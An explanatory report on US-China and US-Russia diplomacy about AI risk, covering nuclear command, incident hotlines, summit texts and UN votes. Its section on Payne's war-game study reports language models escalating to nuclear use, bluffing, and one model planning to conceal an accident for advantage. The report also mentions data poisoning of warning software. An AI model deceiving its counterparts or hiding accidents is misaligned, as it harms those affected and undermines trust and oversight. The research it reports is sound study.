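# US-China and US-Russia Talks on the Risks of AI, and How Common Ground Is Built Before Formal Agreement

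## What are these channels, and who takes part in them?

As of late 2026, the United States and China have an official dialogue on artificial intelligence and have agreed to set up a line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The line is probably not yet in service, since US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as a plan on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The United States and Russia do not appear to have any channel devoted to AI, though a confidential one is possible. New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

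A bilateral channel is any standing way for two governments to communicate on a subject, from regular talks to an emergency line. It need not lead to an agreement. How useful it is for addressing a given danger depends largely on who represents each government and what they have the authority to settle.

### The three states

The United States, Russia and China hold about nine in ten of the world's nuclear warheads. The figures below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

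| Estimated warheads, January 2026 | Deployed | In storage | Usable stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |
| World (nine states) | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The usable stockpile is the more useful number because it excludes warheads already taken out of service. These figures are estimates, and they have become harder to make because Washington and Moscow no longer declare data about their forces, as New START required. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had a stockpile of about 4,600 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is more likely. Their figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is based partly on what US officials told them privately. China's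 arsenal is growing faster than any other country's, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile.

The order is different in AI, where American companies make the most capable models and Chinese companies are their closest rivals. China's main handicap is computing hardware. The best Nvidia chip it can buy under US license is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. He thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", though he is an official with an interest in saying so. Russia has developers, notably the bank Sber and the search company Yandex, but their models do not compete with American or Chinese ones. The United States therefore faces different questions with China, its nearest AI rival, than with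 Russia, its nearest nuclear equal.

### Three risks that talks tend to mix

"AI risk" in these talks can mean AI in nuclear systems, AI in conventional forces, or accidents and misuse involving advanced civilian models.

The nuclear risk concerns command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and decides on and orders nuclear use. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that China's infrared satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then probably corroborate it. Russia and the United States also want two independent methods of detection to confirm an attack before they authorize retaliation. In principle, software could be used at any of these steps, to sort the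 sensor data, judge whether two signals match, or rank the options put before a leader. The worry is that no one would have time to question a false alarm or a bad recommendation.

Every nuclear state keeps its command systems secret, so it is hard to establish how far they use machine learning. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning already contributes to many of these systems. They report that it is currently assumed to be used mostly for support work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis, but outsiders cannot check this assumption.

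Talks on this subject usually aim for strategic stability, a condition in which neither nuclear rival has a strong reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. A single change can strengthen stability in one way and weaken it in another. If China can launch its missiles on warning, a rival gains less by trying to destroy them in their silos, but Chinese leaders have less time to find out that a warning was false. The phrase also has a looser diplomatic use. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, where Xi Jinping spoke of building a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". He meant the whole relationship, including trade, drug enforcement and online fraud, so a commitment described this way may not concern nuclear forces.

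AI in conventional forces covers drones that select targets, software that recommends strikes, and planning tools. Errors in these systems can kill people even when no nuclear weapons are involved, but conventional and nuclear risks overlap. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers, and by Kristensen and Korda's count the fleet fell from around 67 aircraft to about 60. A nuclear state under conventional attack like this has to judge whether someone is trying to disarm it. Russia has fired the Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads, but it can also carry nuclear ones, so the target has to judge which kind is on board. Both situations are dangerous without AI, and faster, more automated forces would leave less time for either judgment.

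Accidents and misuse involving civilian models begin with companies and their customers. A model might break into foreign computer networks during a test, or criminals might use one for an attack that the victim blames on a government. Both governments have such concerns, though not the same ones. Bessent has complained that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used for cyberattacks. EconoTimes reports that China's commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their export-control list, partly because of the risk that AI escapes control or spreads improperly. The agreed incident channel seems to cover these risks, since Bessent described it as a way to report a serious incident involving either country's models.

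Officials often cover all of this with one principle, human control, meaning that people, not software, make a given decision. States differ, sometimes widely, on what it requires in practice, as two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting show. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account, in which both presidents agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the Chinese readout, Xi asks that AI always remain under human control, and there is no mention of military decisions. The two accounts are compatible but describe different commitments.

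Even Bessent's more specific wording is ambiguous. He did not define a "major" operation. "Involved" might mean that an officer weighs the evidence and decides, or that an officer has ten seconds to approve a machine-generated list. For a civilian model, human control has a different meaning, roughly that its developers can see what it is doing and stop it.

### What each kind of channel can decide

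A summit between leaders has the most authority but the least time. Donald Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by November and were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel at their September meeting. Leaders can settle questions in an afternoon that officials would otherwise discuss for years. But they cannot work out technical procedures, and a US president cannot ratify a treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A summit often produces just a few sentences, and each side may publish its own version.

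The American text from September, for example, announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text announces an "AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. (Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general; it does not imply AI beyond human ability.) The American text puts the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese text "in November 2026". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese government continued to write "AI". The difference in names matters little, but a similar difference over the meaning of "incident" would matter more. Both texts use that word, and neither quoted passage defines it.

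In a working dialogue, officials meet on instructions from their capitals. They can ask what the other side means, compare practices and draft language for their leaders to approve, but they cannot promise anything their instructions do not allow. The US-China AI dialogue has a mandate to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but not to negotiate limits. Bessent's expectations were fairly modest. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he told an audience in New York that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

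A military line connects defense officials or commanders, who ordinarily use it to explain exercises or agree how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet at close quarters. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that US-China military talks were continuing alongside the new AI arrangements. Officers on such a line could explain what an unmanned aircraft was doing over a disputed sea, but they have no say over what a private laboratory releases, and only the political leadership can change a country's policy on military AI.

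An emergency line is meant to carry a message quickly to someone who can act on it, not to make decisions. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. People still call it the red telephone, although it began as a teletype link. Berkowitz notes that some have used the same name for the US-China incident channel, but it remains unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

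Such a line is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that reduces misreading without limiting weapons. Other examples are advance notice of a missile test and an invitation to observe an exercise. Governments find these measures easier to accept than arms limits because both sides keep their capabilities, which is also the measures' drawback. New START combined the two approaches by capping deployed strategic forces and requiring the two parties to share information about them.

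Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, which includes every channel described so far. Track 1.5 brings officials and outside experts together unofficially, with the officials usually attending in a private capacity. Track 2 involves only non-officials, such as academics, retired officers and company researchers. Neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 can commit a government to anything. Participants can try out proposals that a minister could not voice without appearing to concede something, and they can keep meeting when official talks stop. The distinction between the tracks is not always clear. Many Chinese foreign-policy scholars, for instance, work at institutes attached to a ministry or the armed forces, which makes them less independent than university professors but possibly better at getting messages to decision-makers.

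### Who speaks for each government

On the American side, the White House sets the terms and publishes the results. It published September's in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent is the leading US official on AI with China, and he pressed for the incident channel in talks before the September summit. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters on September 20, when the two sides were discussing a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

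The State Department handles treaties and arms-control diplomacy, and reports to the Senate on talks about shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Pentagon runs US forces, including nuclear forces, and talks to other militaries. The Commerce Department has no obvious place in the AI dialogue but can affect its mood. It further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

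He Lifeng leads China's economic team, which also handles the AI talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's statement that the first session took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round. One advantage is that Bessent and He already meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But this arrangement also puts AI safety next to tariffs and chip exports, and either side may be tempted to trade one against another. Neither man commands any weapons, so talks about AI in early warning would need people who do not normally attend trade talks.

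For China, those people would come from the foreign ministry, which conducts arms-control diplomacy, and from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and the PLA's Rocket Force operates the land-based nuclear missiles. The defense ministry is the usual contact for foreign militaries but does not command the forces, so an American official who contacts it may not reach anyone who can give an order.

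Russia's foreign ministry negotiates on arms control, while the General Staff plans military operations and oversees the nuclear forces. Both answer to the president, who approved the current nuclear doctrine by executive order in November 2024. It is not clear which of them would lead on AI. Talks about software in missile warning could make little progress without the General Staff, because the diplomats do not run the systems. Bessent would have no natural counterpart in such a meeting, so the State Department and the Pentagon would be more likely to take part for the United States. The talks would probably start with nuclear forces, whereas the US-China dialogue has started with commercial models.

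## Why are relations between nuclear rivals thought central to AI risk?

If a nuclear war began by mistake, it would probably be because one government's leaders wrongly believed that another country was attacking or about to attack, and acted before they could find out otherwise. AI could make such a misjudgment more likely in several ways. In most of them, the danger depends on what a particular rival is doing or seems to be doing. This is the main reason people worried about AI pay so much attention to US relations with China and Russia.

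### Pathways from AI to nuclear war

The most direct way AI could contribute to a nuclear launch is through a false or misread warning. Software that sorts satellite and radar data might classify something harmless as a missile, or a single launch as the start of a large attack. Machine learning is poorly suited to this job because it depends on examples, and no country has data from a real nuclear missile attack. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, by two researchers at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, points out that a system may do well in simulations and still fail in operation. An opponent could also poison the training data with misleading examples so that the software later ignores a particular kind of threat, and the operators might not notice until a crisis. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports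 that many experts, including former military officials, fear that corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch decision.

A false warning does harm only if people believe it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even against other evidence. RSIS's researchers think it would be strong in nuclear command, because operators would be under pressure and a model's advice can look more objective than a colleague's. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had in fact set off the sensors. Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new. An officer today might find it harder to doubt software that had been right for years, and then a human in the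 loop would add little protection.

AI could also shorten the time for decisions. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine offshore may take much less. RSIS's researchers expect fast AI outputs to leave less room for deliberation and diplomacy. Faster analysis should also get assessments to leaders sooner, which would give them longer to think. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the rival. If one side can plan and strike faster, the other has a reason to automate its own response, and both may end up with less time than either would have chosen.

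Better tracking of hidden weapons is a slower and less visible danger. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after being attacked. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide much of that confidence because they are hard to find. Machine learning could help a rival search for them by combining satellite images, radar, sonar and intercepted signals to detect patterns too faint for human analysts. A government that feared this might disperse its missiles, keep them on higher alert, let commanders launch without approval from the capital, or plan to fire as soon as it detected an attack. Each step would protect its forces but also make an accident more likely, and could look to the rival like preparation for war.

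This can happen even if the rival can't find the submarines, because the fear that it could is enough. How close anyone is to finding them is secret and disputed. The oceans are large, and the hiding side can use decoys and its own AI. China has more reason to worry than Russia, because its much smaller stockpile would leave it fewer weapons after a successful first strike.

Cyberattacks on command systems create a similar problem. An intruder might insert false data, block an order or just watch. A government that discovers the intruder during a crisis cannot easily tell whether it has found a spy or the first stage of an attack meant to stop it from retaliating. Some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an operation against them meant to win a conventional battle could look like the start of a nuclear war. AI models that find and exploit software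 flaws make intrusions easier and let more people carry them out, including criminals whose work the victim may blame on its rival.

A government might give up some human control on purpose. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. If leaders believe this, they have a motive to automate part of a threat and tell the other side about it, which is the opposite of what most proposals for talks ask them to do.

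The evidence for these pathways is uneven. False alarms have happened repeatedly with older technology, and researchers have studied automation bias for decades in aviation and medicine. The arguments about tracking and AI-assisted intrusion into command systems rest mostly on reasoning about what governments would fear. Machine learning appears to have played no part in any publicly known nuclear alert.

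### How much a single alert is worth

False alarms are a bigger problem than a warning system's accuracy might suggest, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance at each check that an attack is under way. The system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks when there is no attack. Over a million checks, the results would be as follows.

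| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No attack | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about 1%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an attack once an alert has sounded:

P(attack | alert) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

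An alert from the system has only about a 1% chance of being real, but an officer who hears that the system is "99% accurate" may well conclude that the chance is 99%. Even if the system detected every attack, the true chance would hardly change. For an alert to be more likely real than false, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to below about 1 in 10,000.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If another system with the same error rates also gives an alert, the chance of a real attack rises to about 50%, and a third alert raises it to about 99%. This is why Russia and the United States want two separate methods of detection to confirm an attack. But the calculation fails if the same software processes both sets of data, or if developers trained two programs on the same simulated attacks. Both might then make the same mistake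 at the same time, and the second alert would add almost no evidence of a real attack. A military could therefore weaken its safeguard by adding AI to satellites and radars that used to work separately, even without changing either sensor.

The starting probability, which depends on what leaders believe about their rival, matters just as much. If leaders in a crisis think the chance of attack is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, a single alert from the same system raises their estimate to 50%. Advance notice of a missile test, or knowledge of how the other side's forces normally behave, can lower the starting probability.

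Real warning systems are more complicated than this. Crews assess whether an apparent attack is real, as well as its size and direction, and they filter out most errors before a leader hears of them. The true chance of an attack on an ordinary day is also presumably far below 1 in 10,000, which would make an isolated alert even weaker evidence of an attack.

### What happens when AI models play the leaders

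Since nobody can run experiments on real nuclear crises, some researchers have had language models make the decisions in simulated ones. Payne, of King's College London, ran the most detailed of the studies described here. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

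On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so the models could bluff. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the options in words and did not show the models the numbers used to score them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a miscommunication or an unauthorized act. It showed the resulting action to both models but told only the one whose move had changed that it was an accident.

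Most games went nuclear. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages in the last row come from very few cases. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is one appearance and 14% is two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war both times through accidents. In one case it had chosen an action just below all-out war, and in the other an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" that it had described as strictly limited to military targets.

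Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, and 18% of the time once tactical weapons were in use. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when losing badly. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all actions.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and the median of its highest escalation scores rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Opposing models had come to predict restraint. In one game, Claude was close to winning on the eleventh of twelve turns and inferred from a nuclear threat GPT-5.2 had not carried out that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne concludes that a model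 that seems cautious in one setting may not be cautious in another, and that safety tests should include time pressure. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios might explain some of the change.

The accidents are probably the most relevant part for diplomacy. At least one occurred in 86% of games, and opponents could not distinguish them from deliberate attacks. Some models also saw an advantage in not disclosing them. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now probably overestimated its willingness to take risks, and planned to use that impression to gain territory. A real government might be tempted to do the same, so a hotline for reporting accidents would not guarantee that governments used it.

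Earlier studies found similar behavior in simpler settings. In Payne's summary, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Small changes in the scenario's framing also strongly affected the models. Payne criticizes such studies for mostly using single decisions or simple payoffs, which left little chance for reputation or learning to matter.

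None of this shows how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. The models faced no real consequences, and had no generals, allies, legislatures or families to influence them. Payne's instructions also pushed them toward conflict to some extent, by giving one leader an "unpredictable" and risk-tolerant personality and, in one scenario, telling the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Every game produced a winner, whereas leaders in real crises often look for an ending that both can describe as a success. We also learn little from these games about how a president would act on a model's advice, which is a more plausible use of AI than having a model play the president. To study that, researchers would need to give experienced officials a model's advice and compare their decisions with those of officials who had none.

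The simulations give governments a reason to be careful about such advice. A defense ministry that tested a model only in calm, open-ended exercises might not know how it would advise during an ultimatum. Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested and may behave differently, but a ministry would need to test them under pressure to find out.

### The case for talking in pairs

The United States and Russia hold most of the world's nuclear warheads, and American and Chinese companies make most of the leading AI models. The US government could therefore address most of the nuclear problem with Russia and most of the AI problem with China.

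There is also a practical argument that does not depend on size, which is that a misperception is always about a particular country. If American sensors show a launch from Russia, the Russian government is the one that knows what it has launched, and a discussion among 193 states would take too long. Officials may also tell one rival things they would never put in a document for all 193, such as how many people must confirm a warning.

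The weakness in this argument is that an attacker would also deny attacking. A denial is useful only if the officials who receive it can check it against, for example, an earlier notification, a known pattern of exercises, or long experience with the person on the line. This is a reason for regular contact before a crisis, especially about software, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show how software makes decisions.

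Ryan Hass and David Edelman, both former US officials, have taken part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI for the Brookings Institution, so they have an interest in bilateral talks succeeding. In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026) say such talks rest on mutual interest, without mutual trust. Edelman compares them to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow could sometimes discuss security despite their hostility. He thinks Washington and Beijing both fear an unintended conflict and the use of AI by terrorists or criminals for biological weapons or cyberattacks. He finds it significant that people in Beijing now complain, as Americans have for years, that AI is moving faster than their government can. He suspects that international organizations would move even more slowly than national governments.

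Shared danger may still produce only modest cooperation, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), because both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete. Trump had told reporters earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." A leader who believes this would find it hard to accept limits on the most capable models. A country gives up much less competitive advantage by explaining an accident or asking about a strange launch, so there is a stronger case for using bilateral talks to prevent misreading than to slow development.

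### What bilateral talks leave out

The companies that build advanced models do not take part when two governments meet. Edelman notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is mainly a private invention with help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were slowing some of their work, without waiting for a treaty. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, so what a company thinks it can safely do depends partly on relations between the United States and China.

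A wider forum is not necessarily better for this. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" at the UN usually means that companies and civil society are not invited. There are exceptions. On September 23, 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face (which hosts AI models for others to use) briefed the UN Security Council. OpenAI also called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings. These channels would have to include many more than two countries, because a model made in California could disable a hospital or a power grid almost anywhere.

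Governments with no advanced AI industry have their own reason to object, because they are, in Edelman's words, "receivers, not givers" of the rules. Some at the UN conference in Geneva wanted a body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They have a strong case on fairness, since a nuclear war between two large powers would harm everyone else. But their proposal is less convincing as a way to prevent such a war, because inspections work only if states allow them, and no nuclear state is likely to open its warning software to inspectors.

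Other nuclear pairs pose a harder problem. India and Pakistan are neighbors, so a missile could cross between them in minutes, and a US-China or US-Russia hotline would not help either country explain a launch. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed with the General Assembly that nuclear decisions need human judgment. India had nevertheless abstained when the Assembly voted on the resolution. Pakistan also abstained, arguing in part that the text overlooked AI's effects on nuclear risk outside command systems.

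The pairs are connected, however. China builds its forces mainly with the United States in mind, India watches China, and Pakistan watches India. If better American tracking led China to put more missiles on alert, India might react, and then Pakistan. An understanding between China and the United States could reduce that pressure even if neither India nor Pakistan took part, but it would not replace contact between those two countries.

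Russia's weaker position in AI is a good reason to leave it out of talks about the most advanced civilian models, at least at first, but not out of talks about nuclear command. None of the pathways described above requires Russia to have a leading model. Less capable software may produce more false alarms, and a state that is behind in AI has more reason to fear what its rival can track. Such a state may also rely on automation to make up for other weaknesses.

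### What the UN and the military AI summits have achieved

The argument for wider forums is weaker because they have won little from the United States, China and Russia. The UN General Assembly voted three times on military uses of AI in December 2025, and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the countries that voted against each resolution or abstained. Newsday reported a separate vote on an international scientific panel to assess AI's effects.

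| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Apparently for | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Scientific panel on AI | 117 | 2 | 2 | Against | For | For |

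China appears to have voted for the text on military AI in general, since the UN does not name China among the states that opposed it or abstained.

Resolution 80/23, on nuclear command, was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the subject. It demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this, calls for confidence-building measures, and puts the issue on the agenda for 2026. The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

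Most of them did not reject human control itself. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored the possible benefits of AI for command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution goes further, because it covers the whole system of sensors, communications and procedures, and asks governments to publish their policies. A state could consistently accept the agreement and reject the resolution, though the United States had also changed presidents in between.

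That change affected other votes. The United States supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the 2025 version, which its delegation said risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", as Klare reports. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) listed only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as voting against the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel joined them in 2025, and China abstained both years.

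The resolutions have led to meetings but not yet to limits. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the resolution on military AI led to a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Talks in Geneva the following month ended with an agreement to keep working on rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the text and left open whether the rules would be binding.

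Support for human control of nuclear weapons is easier to get from states that don't have them. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for such control in December 2026, but the nuclear powers did not attend their conference. Such appeals may gradually make it embarrassing for a government to automate a launch decision, but Washington cannot learn from them what Moscow's software does.

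On civilian AI, the three states have sometimes cooperated at the UN. In 2024 China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States led. The United States then supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. But the United States later voted against the scientific panel, joined only by Paraguay. A US diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

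Russia is more willing to use the UN for civilian AI than for weapons. In November 2026, a UN committee approved Russia's draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). In Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov presents the vote as a victory for countries that want a digital future not dictated by certain states and corporations. The resolution may help Russia win friends, but it leaves out military uses and so does not address the risks that make Russia important to AI safety.

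The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began outside the UN, partly so that interested governments could make progress without everyone's consent. RSIS (2026) reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024. Pandey (2026) reports in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that only 35 of 85 participating countries at first endorsed the "Pathways to Action" at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. The list of endorsers in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. It includes Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the United States, China, Russia or India.

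Of the three summits, A Coruña was the first whose document neither Washington nor Beijing supported. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that delegates blamed some of the wider reluctance on tension between the United States and its European allies, so objections to the text don't fully explain the low number of supporters. RSIS doubts whether there will be another summit and thinks any future one should aim for more than an outcome document.

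Seven months after both countries declined to endorse the A Coruña document, Trump and Xi agreed to a bilateral AI dialogue. This suggests that their governments object less to discussing AI than to discussing it in a large group that might set rules for them. They may also have agreed because the dialogue requires much less of them. The document concerned how armed forces should use AI, while the two presidents promised an exchange of views.

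## What have the US and China agreed about AI since 2023?

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. None of these commitments is legally binding or limits what either country may build. The two governments have also held few meetings. Officials held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and the next known session was in New York in September 2026, as part of a trade negotiation.

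### Woodside, November 2023

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on November 15, 2023, in Woodside, near San Francisco. China had cut off most high-level military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The presidents agreed to restore those contacts and agreed that their governments should talk about AI.

The two sides published no joint text. In the American account, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Chinese account listed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI among several new or resumed exchanges. Neither government gave a date, an agenda or the rank of the officials who would attend.

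The presidents did not pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command or autonomous weapons such as drones, although some press reports before the summit had predicted that they would. The Biden administration cared most about military uses. Xi complained about export controls, which Washington had extended to more AI chips a month earlier, and he wanted China to help write the international rules. Two weeks before Woodside, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with more than two dozen other governments. They had already accepted in general terms, then, that the most capable models could do serious harm, but they had no regular occasion to discuss it with each other.

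### Geneva, May 2024

The first round of talks took six months to arrange. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold it in the spring. The delegations met in Geneva on May 14.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. The group was reasonable for a first conversation about civilian AI but less suitable for one about nuclear command, since a diplomat responsible for relations with America would not know how the Rocket Force handles a warning.

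American officials had told reporters beforehand that they did not expect concrete results and would not negotiate over technology controls. After the talks, each government published its own summary. The Americans described an exchange about managing AI risks and said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

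The Americans wanted to talk about what AI might do, while the Chinese also wanted to talk about who was allowed to buy the hardware for it. The two governments still spoke of a second round when Sullivan visited Beijing that August, but they never held one. The Geneva talks may have helped prepare the statement that Biden and Xi made six months later, but this is hard to judge because neither government published what its officials said about nuclear weapons.

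### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on November 16, 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement on nuclear weapons is the most specific thing the two countries have agreed about AI, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

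The United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, together with Britain and France, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China did not do so publicly until Lima. It gave up little, since there is no sign that it had planned to let software order a nuclear attack. The commitment can still be useful, because the United States may not have known what China intended.

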